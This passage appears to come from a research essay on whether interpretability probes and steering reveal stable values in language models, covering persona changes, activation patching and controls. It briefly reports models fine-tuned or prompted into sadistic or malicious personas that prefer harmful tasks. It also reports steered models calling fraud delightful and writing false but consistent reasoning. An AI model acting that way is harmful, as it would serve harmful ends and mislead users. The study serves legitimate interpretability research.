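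All of these characters existed only in the prompt. For a test closer to the one at the end of the previous section, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen to be a sadist. It then chose harmful tasks 78% of the time, while its scores on knowledge and arithmetic tests stayed within about a point of the original's. Since its preferences had changed and its knowledge largely had not, an evaluative readout should have followed the change, but the Assistant's probe predicted the sadist's utilities at −0.10, and a probe trained on the sadist predicted the Assistant's at 0.05. A probe trained and tested on the sadist reached 0.71, so the activations did contain its preferences, but not along the old direction.

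This failure could mean that fine-tuning creates new mechanisms where a prompt reuses existing ones, or it could be due to the model, since the failure was on Qwen and the successful transfers between prompted personas were on Gemma. An experiment on Llama-3.1-8B suggests that the model matters. The researchers used eleven versions that others had fine-tuned to have a particular character, such as sarcastic, poetic or covertly malicious. The original model's probe predicted the utilities of all eleven better than the original utilities did. For the malicious version, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.25 with its utilities, compared with −0.14 for the original utilities. The researchers chose the best layer for each character, which somewhat inflates the probe's results. Fine-tuning alone therefore does not always stop the probe from transferring, but nobody has yet separated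 the effects of model, size and training.

### When harmful tasks score higher

Changing Gemma's persona can reverse its relative ratings of harmful and benign requests. Gilg and colleagues paired 500 harmful requests with benign ones on the same topics, wrote a compliant reply to each, and read the probe at the end of the reply. Harmful requests scored 4.52 lower than their benign counterparts on average when Gemma was the Assistant, but 1.15 higher when it was Damien Kross. With the text encoder, which received the same conversations, they scored 3.23 lower for the Assistant and 1.01 lower for Damien Kross, so the gap shrank by about two thirds but did not reverse. Aura's prompt also narrowed Gemma's gap without reversing it, so an unusual persona is not enough by itself to reverse the ratings.

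The gap reversed only on Gemma and only at the end of the reply, when Gemma's side of the conversation already contained a harmful answer. At the end of the user's request, the gap narrowed towards zero on both models but never crossed it, and the same was true on Qwen at the end of the reply. The probe learned to predict Gemma's choices at the end of the request, before the model had written anything, so the reversal did not appear at the position where the probe was trained.

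The encoder also complicates the interpretation. At the end of the request, it distinguished harmful from benign tasks better than the probe did, and it was competitive with the probe at separating true from false statements and political positions. When a prompt told the model to lie, the encoder's ratings of true and false statements reversed, as Gemma's did. The encoder makes no choices, so representing the prompt well can be enough to produce a reversal. Gilg and colleagues reply that the encoder's failure to reverse on harmful tasks is more informative because it did reverse elsewhere. They add that the encoder's probe learned from the model's utilities and may have picked up some evaluative structure. Both points are reasonable, but the case for a valuation still rests on one contrast, in one model at one position, and on the steering results.

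### Rewording, and a scale whose ratings change

None of these experiments tests whether the readout stays the same when the tasks are paraphrased. The closest comparison concerns the model's choices. Gilg and colleagues added "You are a helpful assistant" to Gemma's prompt, which should make little difference to a model that already behaves like one, and measured the utilities of 200 tasks again. The new utilities correlated at 0.975 with the originals. This is good evidence that the default preferences survive a harmless addition to the prompt, but the researchers did not report readouts under the new prompt.

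The probe reads each task alone, so changing the order or labels of the options cannot change its readout. A constant readout when the model's answers flip with the order would therefore not be evidence of stable values. To test for that, a researcher would need to read the activations while the model processes both options together.

In one experiment, the researchers presented the same two tasks in both orders, copied the activations at the end of the prompt from one run into the other, and checked whether Gemma's choice changed. In a subset of runs, it changed about 84% of the time. Changing the labels from A and B to 1 and 2 reduced this only to about 75%, so most of the stored information about the choice did not depend on the labels. When the second prompt contained two different tasks, the choice still changed about 31% of the time, so the activations must also carry something like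 "take the one in this position", whatever the task. The end of the prompt therefore holds both a preference for a task and a preference for a position, and a readout from that point could mix them.

This probe is well suited to the simpler experiment that the fourth premise needs. A researcher could paraphrase each task in ten ways, find the pairs where paraphrasing changes the choice, and see whether the two readouts also switch order. The biographies give some reason to expect that they would, since one sentence about a character's interests was enough to reorder the tasks. A paraphrase that changes only the grammar might not have this effect, but one that hints at a different speaker or setting might, which would favour the context-relative reading.

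On the fifth premise, the study gives the clearest example so far of a partly stable scale with unstable ratings. In Gemma, one direction predicts and steers the choices of characters with different preferences, and the tasks' positions along it change with the character. Williams notes that a model that merely plays its characters would show the same dependence on persona, so the finding does not establish whose preferences these are. It does limit what a favourable readout can mean. If a probe trained on the default Assistant rates a wealth tax highly, the rating belongs to the Assistant. The same probe would probably give a lower score while the model writes as a libertarian columnist, but perhaps not low enough to match the columnist's view, because the probe would still lean towards the Assistant's.

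## What steering can and cannot show

The third premise is that the model's choices depend on the quantity a probe reads. Researchers test it by adding a direction, removing it, or swapping activations between runs, and each operation supports a different conclusion. Adding Gemma's preference direction to one task and subtracting it from another could reverse almost any of the model's choices, but removing the direction changed very few of them. These results are compatible because adding and removing a direction test different things.

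### Adding, removing and swapping

Let h be the activation vector at some token and layer, and let v be a direction of length 1. Adding the direction replaces h with

h + αv,

where α sets the strength. If the answers change as expected, the direction can move the output, at least on those prompts. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as evidence of sufficiency in a context. It doesn't show that the model normally uses the direction. A person can move a car by pushing it, but cars don't usually move that way.

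Removing the direction replaces h with

h − (v·h)v,

which sets the readout to zero. If the answers change, the model apparently needed the direction on those prompts. If they don't, the same information may be available elsewhere. Suppose three directions carry a preference and any one of them is enough to settle the choice. A push along any of the three can change the choice, but removing just one will not. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a similar result for swapping activations and deleting parts of a model's weights. In its idealised model, one component can be enough to flip a decision even though no single component is necessary. *Many Are My Names* (2026), which studies the features behind a model's personas, prefers steering to removal for this reason. Redundancy would also explain the results on Gemma, where several directions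 at right angles predicted the model's preferences. A change after removal can be misleading too, because a readout of zero may be far from neutral, as it was for Tam's partisan direction.

To swap activations, researchers run a model on two prompts and copy activations from one run into the other. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) ran prompts with and without an instruction to avoid a target word, then copied activations from the uninstructed run into the instructed one, one layer at a time. If the target word became more likely, the activations copied at that layer contained something that promoted it. Because the copied activations come from a real run, they are less likely than arbitrary changes to put the model in a state that no text would produce.

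*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that a successful swap of activations identifies one sufficient way to control the behaviour, but doesn't show that those activations are necessary or that no others would work. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) is less careful and says that swapping allows "definitive causal claims".

A swap of the whole activation vector also replaces much more than a value. To test a particular direction, a researcher can replace only the readout in run A with the readout from run B:

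h_A + (v·h_B − v·h_A)v.

If A and B concern a policy the model opposes and one it favours, the swap tests whether the readout affects the choice. If they are two wordings of the wealth tax question, it tests whether the readout explains why the answers differ. The noise reading makes a much more specific prediction than that steering will work. Swaps between policies should change the answer, but swaps between wordings should not, because the valuation is the same in both wordings.

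### Why a strong effect fits every reading

Suppose a model says yes to a wealth tax with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)),

where s is the balance of everything pushing towards yes or no, and steering changes s by 2. A model that is evenly split goes from 50% to 88%. A model that already says yes 95% of the time goes to 99%, or falls to 72% if the push is in the other direction. The evenly split model moves the most.

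A strong steering effect is compatible with all three readings. On the absence reading, it would be expected because the push supplies an attitude that the model lacked. On the noise reading, the push changes an existing valuation. On the context-relative reading, the push may change the character the model plays, for instance by turning a financial adviser into a policy analyst.

The steering strength needed to reverse an answer is more informative. If reversing a model's support for the wealth tax takes strong steering in every wording, but reversing its support for an unfamiliar policy takes almost none, the wording does not easily explain its support for the tax. A habit of choosing the first option would also be hard to reverse by steering, so the researcher would have to balance the order of the options.

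### A specific value or general approval

Steering might change a model's attitude to the wealth tax or make the model more approving of everything. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied directions for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from their own company, Anthropic. The model wrote short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. To find the directions, the researchers averaged the model's activations on the stories for each emotion, subtracted the average across emotions, and removed the main sources of variation in neutral text.

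The researchers also had the model choose between 64 activities, presenting every pair in both orders, and converted the choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. When they asked the model about each activity separately, the readout of the "blissful" direction on the words naming the activity had a correlation of 0.71 with its Elo score, and the "hostile" readout had a correlation of −0.74.

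The researchers then steered half of the activities and left the other half unsteered. Adding the "blissful" direction raised the steered activities' scores by 212 on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. A gain of 212 would move formatting tables level with translating text, while a loss of 303 would move it level with being compared unfavourably to another AI system. Across 35 emotions, the effect of adding a direction correlated at 0.85 with how strongly its readout had tracked the original preferences. A general disturbance would be unlikely to produce this pattern, so the correlation is good evidence that the directions can influence the model's stated preferences.

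The influence is general. The directions came from stories about other subjects, and they also respond to the emotions of users and fictional characters. The more pleasant an emotion was, the more positively its readout tended to correlate with preference (r = 0.76). But an activity's "blissful" readout doesn't always match the model's ranking. Openly admitting uncertainty had the highest Elo score but a readout of only 0.004, while working on something "genuinely boring", which the model usually rejected, had a readout of 0.023. Steering with the "blissful" direction apparently makes an activity more attractive to the model, regardless of how it ranked before.

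Steering may also make the activity harder for the model to recognise. The preference experiment used a strength of 0.5, meaning that the added vector was half as long as an average activation vector. The researchers also asked the model to describe defrauding elderly people while steering it. At a strength of 0.3, it called fraud "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, it wrote about brightening someone's day and did not mention fraud. Part of the change in the Elo scores may therefore come from the model failing to recognise what it was choosing.

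Lu and colleagues also found a general direction, but started from opinions rather than emotions. They asked Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to support or oppose 175 statements, such as that abortion should be a legal option. In the model's middle layers, the first principal component of the activations correlated with the final choice at 0.89. Adding this component to the activations made the model more supportive of the statements and more likely to call news headlines positive. It also shifted the model towards the positive word in pairs such as "correct" and "incorrect", but had no significant effect on the choice between neutral words such as "apple" and "banana".

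The same axis distinguished statements the model accepted as true from those it rejected, such as claims about which letter comes first in the alphabet. Scores along it correlated at 0.995 with scores along an axis fitted to those claims. This correlation is weaker evidence of a single axis than it appears, because the model's answers fall into two groups, right and wrong, and any two directions that separate the groups well will give highly correlated scores. The axes themselves correlated at only 0.64. Steering gives better evidence that approval and assent overlap, because adding the axis derived from opinions also changed the model's factual answers.

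Steering changed the model's reasons as well. Lu and colleagues pushed the model towards false answers and asked it to reason before answering. To defend the claim that "ice" comes before "house" in alphabetical order, it wrote that "i" comes before "h". On a question about toads and frogs, it stressed their differences when pushed towards no and their biological relationship when pushed towards yes. In all eight models tested, a stronger push towards the wrong answer led to more reasoning that was false but consistent with that answer. A steered model's explanation of why it supports a wealth tax is therefore not independent evidence that it values the tax.

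If a direction encodes general assent, a researcher who asks only one question can easily misread the effect of steering along it. Suppose a model agrees 70% of the time that a wealth tax is a good idea and 30% of the time that it is a bad idea. Adding 1.5 to the log-odds of "yes" raises these figures to 91% and 66%. The first increase alone suggests that the model supports the tax more strongly, but the two together show that it has mainly become more agreeable. Steering experiments need reversed questions for the same reason that Huang needed them to measure yes/no bias.

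A political direction should be more specific. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) averaged Llama-3.1-8B's activations separately on liberal and conservative texts and took the difference between the two averages. They added this direction to the outputs of 256 attention heads, a quarter of the total, and gave the model the Political Compass Test at a temperature of zero. The answers moved towards the intended side under all 11 phrasings of the request. Directions computed from English texts also shifted answers as intended in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French.

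The test includes both left-wing and right-wing propositions, so a greater willingness to agree would not easily produce these shifts. The direction is therefore more specific than general approval, but it covers a whole ideology rather than an attitude to any one policy. The labels used to find it recorded the political leaning of texts rather than the model's own choices, so adding it may simply make the model write as a conservative or a liberal would.

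The consistency across 11 phrasings is not evidence of a stable preference either. The phrasings changed the request, for example from "What is your view" to "How do you feel", but not the propositions. The steering was also very strong, at 25 times the standard deviation of each head's normal readouts. If rewording changes the balance between yes and no by 1 and steering changes it by 10, every phrasing will shift in the same direction regardless of what the model preferred. Gurgurov and colleagues could steer the answers to the left or to the right, and the model is very unlikely to have had a stable preference for both.

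In languages other than English, steering sometimes made answers unusable. In Turkish, steering to the left raised the average number of unusable answers from 0.6 to 32.8 out of 62. The researchers report no comparison with random directions, so it is unclear how much steering of the same size in a random direction would have moved the scores.

### When steering fails or moves the wrong thing

A good average effect can hide failures on individual questions. If steering moves the balance towards the intended answer by 1 on average, and its effects are normally distributed across questions with a standard deviation of 1, it moves about 16% of them the wrong way. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) investigated this problem in Llama-2-7B-Chat, using difference-of-means steering vectors and 36 sets of two-option questions about the behaviour and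 personality of AI assistants.

Braun found that steering was more reliable when the activation differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions, and when the positive and negative examples separated well along the steering vector. Braun concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship between separation and steering success across 50 behaviours. Both results may be right, because that paper measured the distance between the averages of the positive and negative examples, while Braun's measure also accounts for how widely the examples scatter around those averages. If steering with a value direction fails, the model may still use the value in a form that one direction captures badly.

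Successful steering is also hard to interpret, because many directions can have the same effect. Braun found that seven types of training prompt produced clearly different steering vectors that worked about equally well. Suppose the answer depends on the activations h through u·h, where u has length 1. Adding αv changes this quantity by α(u·v), so only the part of v that lies along u matters. Two perpendicular unit vectors can each have a cosine of 0.5 with u, and each will then have half the effect of u. Steering would work with either, though neither is the direction the model uses.

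A steering direction can even act on the answer's label instead of its meaning. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) extracted directions from judgments about social norms, where A meant taboo, B normal and C expected. They then changed what the letters meant but kept the directions fixed. If the directions acted on meaning, steering towards "expected" should still favour that judgment under its new letter.

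When the letters were reassigned so that A meant expected, B taboo and C normal, steering mostly favoured the originally targeted letters over the targeted meanings. It increased the log-probability advantage of those letters by 3.00 on average and reduced that of the meanings by 0.33. These figures are averages over four models, with the effects of random directions subtracted. The effect appeared mainly in later layers. On another dataset of everyday moral judgments, steering followed the meaning more than the letter, so the results of one steering experiment may not carry over to another.

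This explanation does not account for all of the findings above. In the opinion questions that Lu and colleagues used to find their axis, A always meant support. But the axis also shifted ratings on a 0-to-9 scale and choices between words whose order the researchers had balanced. Sofroniew and colleagues applied steering to the words naming the activities and tested both orders, so a preference for one letter would largely cancel out.

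### Controls and small pushes

The basic control is to add a random direction of the same length. If that changes the answers as much as the value direction does, the effect probably comes from disturbing the model. Gemma's preference direction passed this test. The test is easy to pass, though, because a random direction is nearly at right angles to u and would typically have less than 2% of u's effect. A direction for option letters or general approval would easily have a larger effect than a random one, so passing does not show that the chosen direction encodes a value.

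Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, used stricter controls. Some were directions fitted by the same procedure but with shuffled labels, and others matched the real direction in how much they changed the model's output on unrelated prompts. The experiments covered four models and seven behaviours, including flattery and refusal. Raj chose the layer and steering strength on one set of questions, then tested the same settings on new questions. The gains on the two sets had a rank correlation of 0.945. At these settings, the real directions did substantially better than the controls.

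Raj also limited how much steering could reduce the models' scores on three ability benchmarks. With a limit of one percentage point, 37.5% of the chosen settings both changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit on new data, compared with 72.7% with a limit of three points. Some of these settings still damaged abilities that Raj had not tested when choosing them, and the effects carried over unevenly to open-ended writing.

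These effects are harder to dismiss than the political shifts in Llama. If steering leaves the model's other abilities almost unchanged, it probably doesn't work by overwhelming the model. If it works on new questions, the researcher can't have tuned it to them. Such effects are the best reply to the general suspicion of steering, and they support the third premise for the behaviours where they appear.

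Researchers can judge whether a push is small by comparing it with the differences that occur naturally. In the experiment on Claude, "blissful" readouts ranged from −0.019 to 0.038 across the 64 activities. If these are cosines, like other measurements in the same paper, the push of 0.5 was almost nine times that range. The strongest push on Gemma was 6% of an average activation's length. Swapping the readouts of two real policies would avoid unnaturally large pushes, because both values would occur without any intervention.

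To check that a small effect is also specific, a researcher could steer the model while asking the wealth tax question, its reverse, and questions about other taxes and unrelated policies. If steering raises support for the wealth tax, lowers agreement that the tax is a bad idea and leaves views on school uniforms unchanged, it is changing something close to an attitude to the tax. Comparing directions cannot replace this test, because in Raj's results the cosine between two behaviour directions predicted only modestly how much steering one behaviour would change the other. A model with no settled view of the tax could still pass the test, so the researcher would also need to examine its unsteered readouts in each wording.

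## When the internal readout and the answer disagree

Suppose a researcher records the unsteered readout for a wealth tax in ten wordings, and it is positive in all ten, including the three in which the model answers no. The noise reading depends on results like this, because the fourth premise is that the readout stays the same when rewording changes the answer. But the result also weakens the case for the readout. Researchers trust a probe because it predicts what the model chooses, and this one predicted the wrong answer in three of the ten wordings.

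### Predicting the answers or staying the same

If a readout predicts every answer, it has to change whenever the answer changes, so it is no steadier than the answers. But a readout that never changes cannot account for why some wordings produce a yes and others a no, and it may have no influence on either. In *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025) give the extreme example of a method that assigns equal probability to every option of every question, which would be perfectly robust to rewording but reveal nothing about the model.

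A defender of the noise reading can reply that a latent preference only has to predict the average answer to a question, as in Thurstone's model. The wording may add error later in the network, between the valuation and the output. In that case, the valuation determines how often the model answers yes, but the wording can change individual answers.

Researchers can test this reply without intervening in the model. Let the balance of everything pushing towards yes on policy j in wording i be

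s_ij = v_j + e_ij,

where v_j is the valuation and e_ij is the error from the wording. Suppose the two are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1. If the error enters after the layer where the researcher takes the readout, the readout is v_j. Across policies, it correlates at 0.71 with the balance in a single wording and at 0.95 with the average over ten wordings. If the error has already entered, the readout is v_j + e_ij, which correlates perfectly with the balance in its own wording but at only 0.74 with the average. The reply therefore requires a readout that predicts average answers better than it predicts the answers to the very prompts it came from. Near-perfect accuracy on individual answers, which would normally count as a success, is evidence against it.

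The choice of training labels can determine whether the probe's readout tracks the average answer or the individual ones. A probe learns to ignore the differences between ten wordings of a policy if they are all labeled with the average answer, and to follow those differences if each wording is labeled with its own answer. It would be fairer to train the probe on one standard wording of each policy and then score the others. Before interpreting the result, the researcher also has to rule out a descriptive representation, since a readout of which party supports a tax would also predict the average answer better than the individual ones.

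### What each reading predicts at each layer

When two wordings of the same question produce opposite answers, the input tokens and output logits differ whichever reading is correct. The readings make different predictions about the layers in between.

If the noise reading is right, the two readouts favour the same side through the middle layers. Information about the wording is present in every layer, but it affects the answer only in later layers, without changing the valuation.

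On the absence reading, the model has no stable value, so there is no consistent internal readout. Scores for different wordings of one policy vary as much as scores for different policies, or they follow the option labels. A direction that separates the yes wordings from the no wordings for one policy fails to separate them for another.

If the context-relative reading is correct, the readouts for different settings should separate early, once the model has processed the cues to the setting, and the differences should be systematic. For example, if phrasing the prompt like a personal finance column lowers the score of a wealth tax, new wordings in the same style should lower it too, and the style should have predictable effects on the scores of other taxes.

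The readouts might also separate early with no consistent pattern. Both Thurstone's model and the absence reading allow for this, so it would not support the noise reading.

To find the layer where two readouts diverge, a researcher needs a separate probe for each layer. In Gemma-3-27B, Gilg and colleagues could already predict task utilities at layer 2 with a correlation of about 0.6, and accuracy levelled off between layers 26 and 35. But the probe directions from early layers were nearly at right angles to those from later ones. With a single probe, a valuation could seem to appear late only because the probe does not fit the earlier layers.

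A preference can also remain readable in layers where it no longer affects the answer. Gilg and colleagues copied activations at the end of the prompt from one run to another, one layer at a time. Copying at any layer up to 24 almost never changed the model's choice. Copying at layers 28 to 34 changed it more than half the time, and copying from layer 35 onwards almost never did, although the preference remained readable well beyond that point. A stable readout from layer 45 would be weak evidence of a preference behind the answers, because the information there apparently no longer affected the choice.

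### Ten wordings of one question

The invented figures below show how the three readings can fit the same ten answers. Wordings 1 to 7 resemble a policy seminar, and wordings 8 to 10 resemble a personal finance column. The final balance is the log-odds of a yes at the output. The last three columns show the middle-layer readout we might expect under each reading, in the same units. Later layers add the difference between the readout and the final balance.

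| Wording | Final balance | Answer | Noise | Absence | Context-relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | yes | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.9 | yes | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1.3 | yes | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 0.4 | yes | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 2.0 | yes | 0.6 | −0.2 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 1.1 | yes | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 0.7 | yes | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.6 |
| 8 | −0.5 | no | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| 9 | −0.9 | no | 0.7 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
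| 10 | −0.2 | no | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.2 |

The sign of the readout matches seven answers in the noise column, four in the absence column and all ten in the context-relative column. If the researcher simply chose the most accurate readout, she would reject the noise interpretation even when it was true.

How much of the difference between the answers is already present in the middle layers depends on the readout. The final balance averages 1.14 in the yes wordings and −0.53 in the no wordings, a gap of 1.68. In the middle layers, the gap is 0.01 in the noise column, −0.05 in the absence column and 1.45 in the context-relative column. By the context-relative readout, 87% of the final gap is therefore in place before the later layers.

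The average readout distinguishes noise (0.64) from absence (zero), while the gap is close to zero in both columns. But a model with a real, evenly balanced preference would also have an average readout of about zero. To distinguish that case from absence, the researcher has to check across many policies whether readouts for paraphrases of the same policy cluster together.

Ten wordings can provide good evidence of a gap but only weak evidence that there is none, because averages of seven and three readouts are imprecise. In the context-relative column, the three "no" wordings have the three lowest readouts, which would happen by chance only 1 time in 120. Even if the readouts separate, ten wordings of one policy cannot show that the finance setting is responsible, since the three wordings may share something else.

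### Readouts that beat the answers

Researchers studying how language models grade text have found internal readouts that are more accurate than the models' answers. In *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed models two texts and asked which was better, for example which summary was more coherent. They completed the prompt once with "Choice 1" and once with "Choice 2", and recorded the activations at the number each time. They then centred each set of activations to remove the difference between the digits themselves, and subtracted one set from the other to remove what the two prompts share.

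The researchers fitted one kind of probe to human ratings and derived another without labels, using the first principal component of the differences. On a collection of chatbot replies, both reached an F1 score of about 0.8. F1 combines the share of a classifier's positive calls that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. Across six other datasets of text quality and common sense, the unlabelled probes matched the reference answers better than the models' own answers did for every model except the smallest, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. The researchers averaged the models' answers over both option orders, so the comparison was fair in that respect. On texts designed to mislead the judge, the probes usually lost less accuracy than the answers did.

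The readout was more accurate than the answers, so it must have disagreed with some of them, and the activations contained information about quality that the answers did not fully express. The noise reading predicts this. But when Maiya and colleagues removed the probe's direction at the last token in every layer, the models' F1 scores changed by −0.01 to 0.03. The answers apparently did not depend on the readout, even though it was accurate and fairly robust.

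Maiya and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is redundancy, as with Gemma's preference direction. The other is that the model may use different features to express a judgment than to assess one already in the prompt. The probes were trained on prompts that already contained the answer. If the second explanation is right, the readout measures how well a given answer fits, and the model may not compute the same thing when it produces an answer itself.

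The results carry over to values only in part. They make it plausible that a readout of the model's activations could indicate support for a wealth tax while its answer opposes one, but they don't show which would be the model's view. Text quality can be checked against human ratings, so a readout that agrees with the raters more often than the answers do is a better measure of it. No such standard exists for the wealth tax, so when the readout and the answer conflict, the readout may be the misleading one.

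Research on factual beliefs appears to show an even sharper contrast between stable internal representations and variable answers. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models on city locations, medical treatments and word definitions. They measured how many true statements a model stopped accepting after it was asked, in effect, to treat some invented statements as true. To test the answers, they put 100 invented statements in the prompt, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". The median model then stopped accepting about half of the true statements about cities that it had accepted before. When the added statements came from well-known fiction instead, the median was 27%.

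To test the representations, Dies and colleagues labelled the same invented statements as true and retrained a probe. The share of abandoned statements stayed below 2% for cities, 4% for medical treatments and 8% for definitions. These low shares could be read as evidence that the models kept their beliefs while their answers varied.

However, the prompt test changed what the model read, while the probe test changed only the labels used to train the probe. The probe test shows that the boundary between true and untrue statements hardly moves when those labels change, but it cannot show what happens inside a model that has just read 100 invented statements. The model's activations for a true statement about Surat might have shifted as much as its answers did. To find out, researchers would have to apply the original probe to activations recorded with the invented statements in the prompt.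 A test of values should likewise take the readout and the answer from the same run.

### Steady measures and influential ones

Even among measures taken from a model's output, how steady a measure is remains a poor guide to what it measures. Shen and colleagues compared three ways of measuring values on 206 questions from the World Values Survey. They used the probability of the option's letter, the perplexity of the whole answer (how unexpected the text is to the model), and the options chosen in ten sampled replies. All three measures shifted considerably when the researchers varied the style of the prompt and the order and labels of the options. Perplexity was the steadiest on average, and larger models were steadier on every measure.

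The same model could also appear responsive or unresponsive to context depending on the measure. When Shen and colleagues added a persona from one of six countries, the letter probabilities of most models moved closer to that country's survey results. The sampled replies of several models, including Llama-3.1-70B, moved much less.

To test whether the measured values related to behaviour, the researchers asked the models to rate actions in everyday scenarios. In one, a couple could take elderly parents into their home or find them a care facility, and the relevant value was the importance of family. The correlations between values and ratings were mostly between 0.1 and 0.3, even after averaging over formats. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for 9% of the variance, so a steady score on a questionnaire predicts little by itself. This doesn't prove that the models lack values, because someone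 who cares deeply about family might still choose the care facility. None of the three measures uses the activations before the output, so the figures do not transfer directly to probes. A probe trained on survey answers would also need to be tested on whether it predicts anything else.

The most direct evidence that a model's stable representations can differ from the ones that influence its answers concerns relations between words. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, studied seven such relations, including opposites and cause and effect, in four Llama and Qwen models. They presented each relation in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple choice. They ranked the attention heads once by how much each drove the answer, which they measured by swapping activations, and once by how similar each head's outputs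 were for the same relation across formats.

The rankings hardly overlapped, sharing at most four of their top 20 heads in any model. Swaps between formats picked out the same influential heads as swaps within a format, so the result did not depend on the kind of swap. For a given relation, the combined output of those heads on open questions was nearly at right angles to their combined output on multiple choice.

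The stable heads could still affect the output, though. Opiełka and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B a prompt that led it to translate "salty" into French, and tried to steer it towards the English opposite instead. A vector built from the stable heads on multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 percentage points. A vector built from the influential heads on the same prompts mainly raised the probability of an opening bracket, which is part of the multiple-choice format. When the prompts used to build the vector had the same format as the prompt being steered, the influential heads usually had the larger effect.

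If values work similarly, a researcher who selects a direction because it stays constant when prompts are reworded may find one that can change the answer but normally contributes little to it. Whether values work this way is an open question, because word relations have correct answers and a model can represent what an opposite is without favouring anything. The experiment still undermines the assumption that the representation that stays constant must be the one that produces the answers.

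### Swapping activations between wordings

When Huang and colleagues swapped activations between political statements and their rewrites, they measured the result with

R = 1 − d_patched / d_0.

Here d_0 is the distance between the rating distributions for the original and reworded statements, and d_patched is the distance that remains after the swap. If rewording moves the ratings by 1.2 points and a swap reduces this to 0.3, R is 0.75. Swapping the whole residual stream gave the highest R, and swapping only the output of an attention or MLP component gave a much lower R.

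This experiment comes closest to testing the fourth premise on values, but its results fit all three readings, because swapping the whole vector replaces much more than a valuation. Huang and colleagues found similar patterns for rewrites that preserved the meaning and rewrites that reversed it. Reversing a statement should change the model's assessment of it, whereas on the noise reading a paraphrase should not. The similarity could be evidence against the noise reading, or whole-vector swaps could be too coarse to reveal the difference. The evidence on paraphrases is also limited to Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B, because paraphrases changed sides too rarely in the two larger models for the analysis.

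A decisive experiment would combine these swaps with a probe for the model's own valuation. The researcher would collect several hundred policies and write many versions of each, some changing only the grammar and others suggesting a different setting. She would balance the order and labels of the options. She would then find pairs of versions to which the model gives opposite answers, track the readouts through the layers, and at each layer swap either the whole activation vector or only the readout.

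Suppose she puts the readout from wording 8 into the run on wording 1, and later layers add what they added before. In the noise column of the table above, both readouts are 0.6, so the final balance stays at 1.6 and the answer is still yes. In the context-relative column, the readout falls from 1.4 to −0.4, which lowers the final balance from 1.6 to −0.2 and changes the answer to no. If swapping the whole vector changes the answer but swapping the readout does not, the cause lies outside the readout. That result would support the noise reading if the readouts are also consistent across each policy's paraphrases, and the absence reading if they are not.

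If swapping the readout between wordings does not change the answer, the probe may have found a direction the model does not use. To check this, the researcher should also swap readouts between a policy the model supports and one it opposes. If that does not change the answer either, the failed swap between wordings is uninformative. She may also need to swap several directions together, since more than one carried information about preferences on Gemma.

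Other patching studies suggest further precautions. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) compares runs of the same logic problem with and without an added prefix. It matches the tokens of the two prompts by content, so that swaps can cover more than the last token. It also leaves out the final layer, where a swap at the answer token comes close to copying the output. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) requires a swap to change the decision when a relevant constraint applies and to have little effect when the constraint is removed. The equivalent here would be to swap readouts between wordings that already produce the same answer, which should change very little.

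Questions that have nothing to do with values are another necessary control. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) reports that when researchers swapped activations between moral sentences, the first MLP layer had the largest effect of any single component. The average effect was 0.316 for moral sentences, 0.300 for sentences about social norms, and 0.202 for neutral sentences. The researchers concluded that this layer carries the identity of the changed word, not a moral attitude. Without the neutral sentences, they could have mistaken the processing of a word for a moral judgment.

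Nobody appears to have run the full experiment on values. Huang and colleagues swapped activations between political rewordings but had no probe for the model's valuation. Gilg and colleagues had such a probe, but they swapped whole activations between two orderings of the same tasks and did not paraphrase them. Gemma-3-27B would be a good model to start with, but a researcher would probably have to use pairs of tasks it likes about equally, since paraphrases are unlikely to reverse many of its stronger preferences.

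## Whether the representation survives a change of persona or conversation

A readout that survives every paraphrase must also meet the fifth premise, that it stays stable when the persona or the conversation changes. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Gemma-3-27B, using directions for factuality and ethics instead of policy preferences.

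### A factuality direction that reverses

The researchers collected yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and balanced them so that "yes" and "no" were equally often correct. They gave the model each question twice, once with each answer already filled in, and recorded the residual stream at the answer. With no other text in the prompt, a logistic regression on these activations separated factual answers from non-factual ones. They summarised the separation over a set of questions as

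margin = Σ_q [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)],

where φ is the readout, a⁺ is the factual answer and a⁻ is the non-factual one. If factual answers score 2 and non-factual ones −2, each question adds 4 to the margin. If the scores swap, each question subtracts 4. A constant bonus for the word "yes" would cancel out, because the questions are balanced.

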